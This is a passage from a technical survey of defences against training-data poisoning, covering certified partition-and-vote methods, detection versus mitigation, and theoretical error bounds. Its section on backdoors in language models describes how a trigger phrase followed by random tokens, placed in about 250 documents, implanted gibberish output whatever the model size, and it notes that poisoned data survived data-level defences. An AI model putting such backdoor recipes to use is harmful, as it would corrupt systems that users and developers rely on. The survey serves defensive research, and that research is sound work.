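Certified predictions are therefore a compromise between detection and mitigation. The defender always gets a model, as in mitigation, but its predictions on some inputs may have no guarantee. A missing guarantee does not imply an attack, since some emails near the cut-off lack one even when the training set is clean. The guarantee depends on the true rule being in the class. If no rule in the class is perfect, an attacker can cause a certified mistake, but only where every low-error rule makes the same mistake.

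### Certification methods from 2025 and 2026

Partition and vote gives a conservative guarantee because it assumes that a single change can turn any classifier's vote. In the spam example, deleting one email raises a part's cut-off only to the next-lowest spam, which may not be enough to change its vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each part's vote, then find the smallest set of flips that changes the overall result. Suppose the vote is 18 to 7 and turning any of the 18 takes four flips. The attacker has to turn six of them, which takes 24 flips, so the certificate rises from 5 flips to 23.

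On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified predictions against a median of 219 flipped labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on the whole set could have much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of such models. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's evaluation had none beyond 500. These results weaken the case for partitioning, at least with learners whose predictions already change little when labels are flipped. With weaker regularisation (a training penalty that limits how closely the model fits its data), more parts helped. The results apply only to flipped labels, and they are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approximate.

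Language models are harder to certify because changing one token (a word or part of a word) can alter all the later ones, since the model writes them one at a time, and because many different texts can be equally acceptable. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where an attacker within the budget cannot change the text at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot make the model produce a specified harmful text. They tested validity on a small language model that calls tools, such as a program for sending payments. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained a copy of the model on each.

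For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the set, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. Without any attack, the ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the 500 models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

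Ghitu and Wicker also tried a known attack that manipulates 10% of the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, and at most 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. A vote of 20 can guarantee an answer against at most about ten changes, and this attack makes far more, so the theory doesn't cover this result. The result is good evidence that voting resists this attack, but not that it would resist one designed to beat the vote.

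Graphs pose a different problem because their examples are linked. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition and vote to graphs by putting each link or label in exactly one part, so that altering a single link or label still affects only one vote. The defender can also mark some of the data as known to be clean.

Other methods leave the ordinary learner unchanged and calculate how much an attacker could change the model it produces. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a lower and an upper bound for every parameter of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) at each training step. The bounds contain every value an allowed attack could produce. If all the models within the final bounds give an input the same label, no allowed attack can change that label.

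This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But the bounds are calculated as if the attacker could do the worst possible damage to every parameter at once, although the examples that would most distort one parameter usually differ from those that would most distort another. This can make the bounds too wide to be useful, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees.

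*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this looseness by treating the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. A solver that finds the optimum gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. So far this works only for small linear models. With 100 training examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when at most five labels were flipped. The guarantee also holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data.

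### What the defender may conclude

The following table compares a mitigation procedure for attacks of size at most k with a detector that is complete and sound against harm. "Harmful" means that the ordinary learner would return a bad model. By definition, each procedure must give the output listed, except with probability δ.

| Training set | Detector's output | What the defender may conclude | Mitigation procedure's output | What the defender may conclude |
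|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Accept", followed by the ordinary learner's model | The model is accurate, but someone may have altered the set | An accurate model | The model is accurate if the attacker changed at most k examples |
| Harmless tampering | "Accept" or "reject" | After "accept", the same as above; after "reject", the same as below | An accurate model | The same as above |
| Harmful poisoning | "Reject" and no model | The set is unsafe for this learner, or the alarm is false | An accurate model | The same as above |

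The defender does not know which row applies and has to judge from the output alone. A mitigation procedure returns an accurate model in all three rows, so the defender cannot tell from the model whether the training set was clean. Either of a detector's two possible outputs would give the defender some information about that.

A detector can leave the defender without a model, and an attacker can use this to block training. Against the simple spam learner, one email with score 0 and the label "spam" is enough to make the hold-out test reject the set. If the attacker slips such an email into every new set, the defender can never update the filter. Attackers can also try to disrupt training when there is no detector. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* shows, in an experiment with 320 medical records, that changing 50 of the target values can stop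 a simple model from settling during training. But a strict detector makes blocking much easier, while a mitigation procedure prevents it for attacks of size up to k.

Mitigation does not alert the defender to an attack, so a company whose spam filter keeps working has no reason to look for the person altering its data. The attacker can continue, and if they later change more than k examples, the guarantee no longer holds and nothing in the output shows this. The hold-out test does not have this weakness, because it is sound against harm for every attack size up to n. A defender who relies on mitigation alone needs some outside reason to believe that the attacker can change at most k examples, such as a limit on how many emails any one user can contribute.

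The guarantee for a mitigated model also does not extend to other uses of the same training set. Partition and vote can produce a good spam filter from a set that contains the email with score 0, but the email stays in the set, and a colleague who later trains the simple learner on that set will get a filter that flags everything. Nor does the guarantee cover other tasks, such as sorting the emails by topic, where different changes may do damage. A detector that is sound against harm has the same limitation. Only soundness against tampering, which no complete detector can fully provide, would cover every learner and every task.

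### Finding the poisoned examples

A detector gives one verdict on the whole training set, and a mitigation procedure may train on bad examples as long as they do little harm, so neither has to find the bad examples. Finding them is a separate task called identification, in which an algorithm returns a list of suspicious examples. A good list contains most of the altered examples and few genuine ones. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) count identification as a kind of detection, alongside methods that flag a corrupted model after training.

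Identification can serve both purposes, because the defender can treat a long list as an alarm, or delete the listed examples and train on the rest. Unlike the other two defences, it also helps trace the bad examples back to the person who supplied them. In the spam filter, the email with score 0 is easy to find, because it is labelled "spam" while the emails with similar scores are all harmless. Other poisoning is much harder to filter out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned training data for language models remained effective after every data-level defence they tested.

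Deleting examples can also do harm, since a filter that looks for unusual examples may remove rare but genuine ones. Even a perfect list of what to delete does not always let the defender repair the set. In the attack that empties the band between 0.50 and 0.52, the replacements are ordinary emails that no algorithm can reliably pick out, and deleting them all would still not bring back the emails that the attacker removed.

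## Training size, detection size and attack size

Whether a defence exists for the spam filter depends on three numbers: the training size n, the detection size m (the number of trusted examples) and the attack size k (the number of training examples that the attacker changes).

With n = 182, m = 0 and k = 1, the learner that picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes has an error of at most 5% with 99% probability. If k rises to 91, no procedure can guarantee this, because half of the set may fit a different cut-off. With m = 130, the hold-out test protects the defender against every k, but only by blocking training. A claim that omits any of the three numbers may therefore describe an easy task or an impossible one.

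### Attack size and sample budget

The attack size differs from the attacker's sample budget, which is the number of examples the attacker draws from D to prepare the attack. Adding one email with score 0 and the label "spam" has an attack size of 1 and needs no samples. Emptying the band between 0.50 and 0.52 changes about two emails in 90, but the attacker must first find the cut-off. An attacker that cannot read the training set needs about 230 emails of its own to locate the cut-off to within 0.02 with 99% probability.

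In Gluch and Goldwasser, K_Attack limits how many samples the attacker can draw. Their attacker sends inputs to a finished model and changes no training examples, so their definitions contain no attack size. The poisoning results in this section limit the attack size instead. Most of them let the attacker know D or read the whole clean set, so a limit on samples would not restrict the attacker.

Papers also count changes differently. Wang and colleagues add up insertions and removals, so replacing one example counts as two changes. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* limit the fraction of examples the attacker can replace, which is k/n here. The factor of two makes little difference to results that give only an order of magnitude.

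### No trusted examples

With m = 0, the defender has only the suspect set and general knowledge of the task. This can be enough when k is small. In the spam example, some cut-off fits every label in a clean set, so a detector can reject every set that no cut-off fits without ever raising a false alarm. With n = 182 and k = 1, this detector is also sound against harm. When it accepts a set, the simple learner's filter has an error above 5% only if at most one clean email scored within 0.05 above the true cut-off, or at most one within 0.05 below it. This has a probability of about 0.2%.

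Larger attacks defeat this detector and every other detector without trusted examples, because the attacker can make data from one distribution look like data from another. On average, this requires altering a fraction of the examples equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5 and the attacker relabels every email between 0.5 and 0.6, about a tenth of the set, as harmless. The result looks exactly like an honest set with a cut-off of 0.6, so a complete detector has to accept it, and the filter's error is 10%.

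Mitigation does no better here. The same set could come from a true cut-off of 0.7 if the attacker had relabelled the emails between 0.6 and 0.7 as spam. Whatever cut-off the defender chooses, its error is at least 10% in one of the two cases. Without trusted examples, both defences therefore need a limit on k/n, and their error guarantees depend on that limit.

### Enough trusted examples to start again

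At the other extreme, mitigation is trivial for every k if the defender has enough trusted examples to learn from them alone. For the spam filter this takes 90 emails, about as many as the hold-out test needs, so a trusted sample large enough to test the model is also nearly large enough to train a replacement.

Harder tasks separate the two numbers. The size of a hold-out test depends on the error rates that the defender wants to tell apart and on the permitted failure probability, while the number of examples needed for learning also grows with the VC dimension d. If d is 1,000 and the permitted error is 5%, learning takes on the order of 20,000 examples in the worst case. A hold-out test with 130 examples can still separate models with 5% error from models with 0.1% error. (The order is not universal, since for some tasks detection takes more examples than relearning.)

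Mitigation is interesting when m is far below the number of examples needed to learn, because the defender must then extract useful information from the suspect set. Gluch and Goldwasser require something similar in their prediction-time result, where training uses K examples and mitigation uses on the order of √K, or about a thousand if K is a million.

Practical defences assume very different values of m. According to *SAGE*, two well-known ones use 100 trusted examples and three others use 1,000. A sixth, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images. A defender with 10,000 trusted images should first check how well a model trained on those alone performs.

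### Half or more of the set corrupted

Once k reaches n/2, the attacker can fill half of the set with honest-looking examples of a different rule, and with m = 0 the defender cannot tell which half is genuine. A few trusted examples can be enough to identify it. Suppose half of the emails follow a cut-off of 0.5 and the other half follow 0.8. The two rules disagree on 30% of emails, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of 13 trusted emails will show which rule is correct. Learning from trusted emails alone would take 90. The smaller number is enough here only because this attack leaves two plausible rules, and a cleverer attacker might leave many more.

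When k = n, the attacker writes the entire training set, so mitigation has to rely on the trusted sample alone. The hold-out test still works. If m is large enough for testing but too small for learning, there is a detector but no mitigation procedure. This reverses the separation in Gluch and Goldwasser, and it can arise here because the training-set definition of mitigation does not allow an alarm.

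### How much error a targeted attack can force

An attacker with a single target can succeed with far fewer than n/2 changes. The number needed depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The class of single cut-off rules has d = 1, because no cut-off can label the lower-scoring of two emails spam and the higher-scoring one harmless.

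Now suppose the filter handles ten languages, each with its own cut-off. The class can label ten emails, one from each language, in all 1,024 ways. Any eleven emails include two in the same language, so d = 10. If the languages are equally common, a training set of n = 10,000 contains about 1,000 emails in each language. An attacker with k = 10 who knows the target's language can make all ten changes there, and so controls about 1% of the emails in that language, although ten emails are only 0.1% of the whole set.

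*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that whenever some rule in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is of order d·k/n. A deterministic learner can achieve this order, and randomness cannot improve it. With n = 10,000, k = 10 and d = 10, d·k/n is 1%.

A direct calculation for the spam filter gives a similar result. Suppose each language uses the simple learner and the attacker may only substitute correctly labelled emails. The attacker succeeds if the target is spam and at most ten training emails in its language score between the cut-off and the target. This happens for about 11 targets in 1,001, or 1.1%, compared with 0.1% without an attack. As k approaches n/d, which is 1,000 here, the attacker can replace nearly every training email in the target's language, and the guarantee becomes useless even though about 90% of the set is still clean.

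### Why randomness helps when no rule is perfect

Often no rule in the class is perfect, for instance because people disagree about what counts as spam. Learning theorists call this the agnostic setting and measure the excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(d·k/n), up to logarithmic factors, and that the learner must use randomness to achieve it.

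To see why, suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to guess the next one. The attacker knows how that toss will land and can change 100 of the 10,000, or 1%. No learner can be right more than half the time, but one that always follows the majority can do much worse. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always turn the majority against the correct answer, making the learner wrong about 98% of the time.

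Suppose the learner instead picks 101 of the tosses at random and follows the majority among those. The attacker will have changed only about one of them, which affects the majority only when the vote is very close. The error is about 58%, so the excess is 8 percentage points, consistent with √0.01 = 10%.

No learner can reduce the excess to a much lower order. As the coin's probability of heads rises from 40% to 60%, any reasonable learner must go from nearly always guessing tails to nearly always guessing heads. This range contains 20 steps of one percentage point, so on at least one step the learner's probability of guessing heads must rise by roughly 5 points. An attacker who controls 1% of the tosses can shift the apparent bias by one step and exploit that rise. With d coins instead of one, the attacker concentrates on the coin that matters, and d·k/n replaces k/n.

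For other classes, training an ordinary learner on a random subsample may not work, because altering a few examples can greatly change its output. The learner in the paper scores each rule by its mistakes on the training set and picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error rises. Altering a few examples therefore changes each probability only slightly. If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite list of candidate rules. With k/n = 0.001 and d = 10, this subsample has on the order of 100 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and probably contains none that the attacker altered.

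The same rate is achievable even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices before changing the data. This is surprising because a learner whose random choices are known behaves like a deterministic one. But the attacker cannot choose D after seeing those choices, so it cannot pick a distribution on which they happen to be bad.

Deterministic learners can still have useful guarantees in this setting. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* gives one whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order d·k/n. It also proves that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the best rule's error on some task. If the labels are fair coin flips, the best rule is wrong half the time, so doubling its error means being wrong almost always. If the best rule errs on 2% of inputs, doubling alone would add only 2 percentage points.

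With n = 10,000, k = 10 and d = 10, the agnostic formula gives an excess error of 10 percentage points, but only as an order of magnitude. With the constants in the published proof, the upper bound is about 20, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For d = 10, the bound falls below 1 only if the attacker controls fewer than about one example in two million. The formulas are more useful for showing how the error scales. If k quadruples, the formula for when a perfect rule exists also quadruples, while the agnostic one doubles. Collecting more data helps only if k grows more slowly than n, and the paper proves that some fixed distributions keep the excess at this order for infinitely many training sizes.

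### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang and colleagues proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a more general link between the data a task needs and the poisoning it can withstand. For a given input, let n₀ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner labels it correctly with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set of size n, an attacker who knows D can reduce that probability to chance with an average attack size of order n/n₀. It covers only learners whose answers depend on the training labels, because a learner that always answers "spam" is right about every spam email and poisoning cannot change its answers.

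Suppose a shop has 100 equally common product codes, and each belongs to a category that only a record of that code can reveal. After 100 records, the learner has about a 63% chance of having seen a given code, so n₀ is on the order of 100. In a set of 10,000 records, the code appears about 100 times. If an attacker gives all of those records the same randomly chosen category, the learner has no information about the code's true category. The formula gives the same attack size, 10,000/100 = 100.

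Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for tasks of this kind and for two others. In one, the inputs fall into perfect clusters and the learner only has to match each cluster to its label. In the other, the classes are round Gaussian clouds with different centres. The general conjecture was still unproved when they published this in 2022.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rates for targeted poisoning agree with the conjecture on average. When a perfect rule exists, learning to error ε takes a number of clean examples n₀ of order d/ε, and the rate d·k/n stays below ε as long as k is below ε·n/d, which is n/n₀. In the agnostic setting, n₀ is of order d/ε² and the limit on k is of order ε²·n/d, which again matches n/n₀. This is good evidence for the conjecture but does not prove it, because the conjecture concerns each input separately.

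If the conjecture is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor. A defence that clearly beats partition and vote would then suggest that a more data-efficient learner exists. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated many more changes than voting when low clean accuracy was acceptable. They built a learner on the same image features, used it in partition and vote, and got similar robustness.

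### Whether the count or the fraction matters

In all of these formulas, damage depends on the fraction of examples altered, so ten in 10,000 do as much damage as a thousand in a million. Backdoors in language models instead require a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

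The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might have hidden a diluting effect of the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still determined success. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

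The difference probably arises because clean data does not contradict a backdoor. In the coin example, every honest toss counts against the attacker's false ones, but ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model what should follow it. The attacker is in effect teaching a second task, and the number of examples this takes need not depend on the amount of clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough against some models, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. It also cites an earlier bound for linear classifiers in which the number of poisoned examples depends on the VC dimension and the attacker's permitted error, but not on n.

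Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of backdoors, and the largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They did not check whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training batch raised the number needed to implant the backdoor, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

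As n grows, the same 250 documents stay just as harmful but become harder to find by random inspection, because they make up a smaller fraction of the training set. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the defender cuts the training text into passages of that length, about one in 29,000 is poisoned for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest. The defender would have to read about 20,000 random passages for the smallest model, and 430,000 for the largest, to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one.

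Partition and vote can in principle handle a constant k, since 250 inserted documents affect at most 250 parts. But an answer is guaranteed against all 250 only if it leads by about 500 votes. That requires at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree, and each would be trained on at most 0.2% of the data.

### Whether the attacker sees the data first

Attacks of the same size can also differ in how much the attacker knows when choosing its changes. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) measured how much this knowledge helps the attacker in one standard problem. Each example is a list of p numbers with independent Gaussian noise, and the attacker corrupts a fraction η of the examples. The defender has to decide whether the true mean is zero in every coordinate or lies at a distance of at least α from zero. This is a test of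 a property of D, and the defender does not have to say whether anyone tampered with the data.

On clean data, the defender can average the examples and check how far the result is from zero. This takes on the order of √p/α² examples, while estimating the mean to within α takes p/α². But one corrupted example can make this test give the wrong answer, even after the defender removes obvious outliers.

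If the attacker sees the data before corrupting it, the best possible test needs on the order of √p/α² or pη²/α⁴ examples, whichever is larger. If the attacker must choose the corruption before seeing the data, the test needs on the order of the largest of √p/α², pη³/α⁴ and the smaller of p^(2/3)·η^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and pη/α². If p = 10,000, α = 0.05 and η = 1%, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the defender needs 160,000 examples against an attacker who sees the data and 40,000 against one who doesn't. Estimating the mean takes 4 million examples in either case.

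This suggests that keeping the training data secret could help a defender, but the best test against the attacker who commits beforehand requires an impractical amount of computation. Canonne and colleagues found a fast test that matches the higher number, 160,000 in the example, and works against both attackers. They also give strong evidence that no efficient test can do better, even against the attacker who commits beforehand. Secrecy therefore appears not to help a defender with realistic computing power in this problem.

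In Blanc and Valiant's simpler description of the gap, a test that needs n examples against an attacker who commits beforehand needs about n^(4/3) against one who sees the data, for suitable parameters. Their theorem guarantees that such gaps are at most polynomial, but the bound can also grow with the number of possible examples. They report that later work found a task with infinitely many possible examples in which the gap has no limit. No finite number of examples is enough against an attacker who sees the sample before adding data, although a finite number is enough against one who doesn't.

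## When one defence can be turned into the other

A defender with a mitigation procedure for a classification task can usually build a detector from it. Building a mitigation procedure from a detector is harder, because a detector that rejects a training set leaves the defender without a model.

### Comparing two models

To build the detector, the defender runs both the ordinary learner and the mitigation procedure on the suspect set S′. The defender then compares the two resulting models' answers on fresh inputs from D that the attacker has neither seen nor changed, and rejects the set if the models disagree too often. These inputs need no labels.

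The error bounds determine how much disagreement is too much. In classification each input has one correct label, so two models that disagree on an input cannot both be right, and if exactly one of them is right, they disagree. The rate of disagreement therefore satisfies

err(A(S′)) − err(Mit(S′)) ≤ disagreement ≤ err(A(S′)) + err(Mit(S′))

Suppose that on clean sets the ordinary learner's error is at most a and the mitigated model's error is at most ε₀. The two models then disagree on at most a + ε₀ of inputs. On poisoned sets the mitigated model's error is at most ε, so if the ordinary learner's error exceeds some harmful level H, the models disagree on more than H − ε of inputs. With enough fresh inputs to estimate the disagreement rate, any threshold strictly between a + ε₀ and H − ε separates clean sets from harmfully poisoned ones. Such a threshold exists only if H > a + ε₀ + ε.

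In the spam filter example, n = 1,000 and k = 10. The ordinary learner is the simple one, and the mitigation procedure picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes. Each bound holds with 99% probability, with a and ε₀ both about 0.5% and ε about 3.5%. If the defender counts an error above 10% as harmful, the two filters disagree on at most 1% of emails after training on a clean set and on more than 6.5% after training on a harmful one. With 250 fresh emails, a detector that rejects at eight or more disagreements mistakes one case for the other less than 1% of the time. Including the chance that a learner exceeds its error bound, the detector raises a false alarm on at most 3% of clean sets and misses at most 2% of harmful ones.

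The hold-out test needs trusted labels, whereas here the mitigated model takes their place. But the comparison is reliable only up to the attack size that the mitigation procedure can handle. Beyond that, both models may make the same mistakes and so agree.

The fresh inputs also have to be genuine. *SAGE* describes defences that collapse when under 1% of their clean examples are poisoned, but the comparison is less fragile. An attacker who replaces two of the 250 fresh emails can hide at most two disagreements. This raises the chance of missing a harmful set from under 1% to about 3%, provided the attacker poisoned the training set without knowing the fresh emails.

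The comparison fails when an input has many correct outputs. Suppose the task is to reply to emails, each email has ten equally good replies, and both models pick one at random. Neither model makes a mistake, yet they disagree 90% of the time, so no threshold on the disagreement rate separates clean sets from harmful ones. A defender who could check whether a reply is good could test the ordinary model directly, without the comparison. Gluch and Goldwasser use a similar comparison to prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification at prediction time, and they note the same limit.

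### Tampering and faults that the comparison misses

The comparison detects only harm, so it accepts a set in which the attacker has swapped training emails for other honest ones. Like the hold-out test, it also misses a backdoor if none of the fresh inputs contains the trigger, such as the odd phrase that gets spam past the filter.

A defender can look for such faults by making the comparison on the input the model is about to answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker alters a finished function so that it gives the wrong answer on one trigger input and few others. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a rule from them, and uses the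 rule to predict the answer to the input it received. It repeats this with new random inputs and concludes that the function was altered if most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

Suppose the class has VC dimension d = 10 and the altered function is wrong on one input in 100,000. A run with 20,000 random inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a wrong label. If it includes none, the method Christiano and colleagues use mispredicts a random input with probability at most about 10/20,000, or 0.05%. The vote over many runs removes the effect of occasional wrong labels. They prove that the best achievable failure probability is of the order of d times the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ, here 10/100,000, or 0.01%.

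This guarantee requires the trigger to be drawn at random from D after the attacker has chosen the original function. Suppose every rule in the class marks exactly one input as spam. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose the rule that marks it as the original, and a rule that marks some other random input as the altered version. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both it would see a rule that marks one input, and a separate, unrelated input. A poisoning attacker usually chooses its own trigger, often one that honest inputs never contain, so the guarantee does not cover the odd phrase in the spam filter.

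When there are only two labels, this kind of detector is also a mitigation procedure, because if it flags the answer "harmless" as wrong, the correct answer must be "spam". A detector that judges a whole training set can't be used this way.

### Collecting new data after a rejection

The most direct repair is to collect a new training set from a source that the attacker cannot reach. This requires a full-size training set, which can be on the order of 20,000 examples for a class with VC dimension 1,000.

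The defender may still need few extra examples on average. If the detector rejects one set in 100, replacing the rejected sets adds an average of about 200 examples per set. But the attacker can trigger a rejection every time, and the defender must then replace every set. Collecting the replacements from the original source is cheaper, but the attacker can poison them too.

### Searching for a set that the detector accepts

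The defender can instead try to undo the attack by searching for a slightly different training set that the detector accepts. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes a similar search for inputs altered at prediction time. When the detector rejects an input, the defender looks for a nearby input that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. If the detector can handle alterations up to a certain distance, the new classifier can handle alterations up to half that distance. The original input lies within half the distance of the altered one, so the search can find at least one accepted input. Any input it finds lies within the full distance of the original, where the detector's guarantee still holds. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

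Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied that a classifier far more robust than the best known one could be built. Such a classifier would be slow but would need no extra data. For one detector, the implied accuracy was 75% at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attacks designed to defeat them, and other researchers later broke many of them.

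The argument carries over to training sets if the detector and the ordinary learner are deterministic and the detector uses no trusted sample. Suppose the detector is complete and is sound against harm for attacks of size 2k, and the attacker changes k examples. The defender searches for an accepted set that differs from S′ in at most k examples and trains the ordinary learner on it. The clean set S is one candidate, and the detector accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ. Every candidate differs from S in at most 2k examples, so an attacker who can change 2k examples could have submitted it. Soundness covers an attacker who reads S and looks for the worst set that the detector would accept, so with probability at least 1 − δ no accepted candidate is harmful. The procedure therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

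This search is easy for the spam filter. The detector that rejects every set that no cut-off fits needs no trusted sample. To repair a rejected set with at most k changes, the defender has to find a cut-off that makes at most k mistakes on it, which they can do by sorting the emails by score and trying every position. With n = 182, the detector's guarantee for two changes becomes a mitigation guarantee for one change.

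The argument fails if the detector relies on a trusted sample T. Soundness then covers only attackers who do not know T, but the search selects a set because it passed a test on T. Each harmful set may have only a 1% chance of passing, but a search through thousands of them will probably find one that does.

The union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates, shows how much stricter the test has to be. If the defender only deletes examples, with n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of 990 examples. To keep the probability of accepting at least one harmful subset below 1%, the test must accept each harmful subset with probability below about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

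The size of the trusted sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, so this requirement is less severe than it looks. A hold-out test that allows no mistakes needs 1,142 trusted examples instead of 90, which is pointless for the spam filter because 90 trusted emails are enough to learn from. But with n = 100,000 and k = 10, the test needs about 2,040 trusted examples, roughly a tenth of what learning a class with VC dimension 1,000 can require. A test that allows a few mistakes, to avoid rejecting good models, needs somewhat more.

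Running time is a much bigger obstacle. At a million subsets per second, checking 2.6 × 10²³ of them would take more than eight billion years, and each check involves training a model.

There may also be nothing for the search to find. Completeness guarantees that the detector usually accepts a random sample from D, but the examples that the attacker left alone are not a random sample, because the attacker chose which ones to remove. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the attacker can typically replace every email that scores between 0.50 and 0.51. The remaining 990 are all genuine and correctly labelled, but only about one in 21,000 random samples of 990 emails would have none in that band. A detector that checks for such gaps will therefore reject the subset that the defender hopes to find.

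A few chosen deletions can greatly distort an estimate, as in the task Blanc and Valiant use to separate adaptive from oblivious deletion. The task is to estimate how many different values a source produces when all are equally likely. With a million possible values, 5,000 draws contain about 12 repeated pairs, and an estimator can use the number of repeats to work out roughly how many values there are. An attacker who sees the sample can delete one example from each pair, about 0.25% of the data. The sample then has no repeats, so the source appears to have far more values than it does.

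Replacing examples instead of deleting them puts the original clean set back among the candidates, but it greatly increases the number of candidates. If each example takes 100 bits to describe, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill ten places, so the hold-out test needs about 14,700 trusted examples instead of 1,142.

### Detectors that point to the bad examples

The search can be much faster if a rejection shows where the problem lies. Bahng and Zhang describe this for estimating the mean of data with variance at most 1 in every direction. The slow method searches all subsets of size n − k for one that also has variance at most 1. If 1% of the examples are corrupted, the accepted subset shares about 98% of its examples with the clean set. The few that differ cannot move the mean far without raising the variance, so the error is of order √0.01, or 0.1. Chosen deletions have little effect on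 this particular check, because removing k examples can raise the variance by a factor of at most n/(n − k).

The fast method computes the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is too large, corrupted examples must be the cause, so the defender removes the points far out in that direction and repeats the check. This takes polynomial time, and its error is of the same order as the slow method's.

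*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends filtering to classification. Its learner predicts labels with a polynomial, and a single corrupted example far from the others can ruin the fit. The learner therefore first removes examples on which some polynomial takes values much larger than clean data would produce, then fits the polynomial with the smallest total error on the rest. Any corrupted examples that remain can do only limited damage. The final error is at most slightly above 2k/n, and in general no learner can do better than 2k/n.

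The method works for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well, and the defender must know the distribution of clean inputs. Klivans and colleagues cite strong evidence that even simple linear rules are too hard to learn efficiently from noisy data without some knowledge of this distribution. A detector that returns only "accept" or "reject" does not provide this knowledge or identify the bad examples.

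### Using the mitigation procedure as the ordinary learner

A mitigation procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the defender could use it as the ordinary learner. No attack of size up to k would then produce a bad model, except with probability δ. A detector that accepts every training set would therefore be both complete and sound against harm. By this argument, a detector exists whenever a mitigation procedure does, even for tasks with many correct outputs.

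The argument is valid, but the resulting detector is useless because its output does not depend on the data. The defender has picked a learner that the attack does not harm. To claim that some task allows mitigation but not detection, one has to rule out this construction.

A detector that accepts everything misses every alteration, so requiring soundness against tampering rules it out. Since no complete detector can fully satisfy this requirement, a meaningful version has to be limited to certain alterations, such as those that result in training sets that would rarely arise from clean data.

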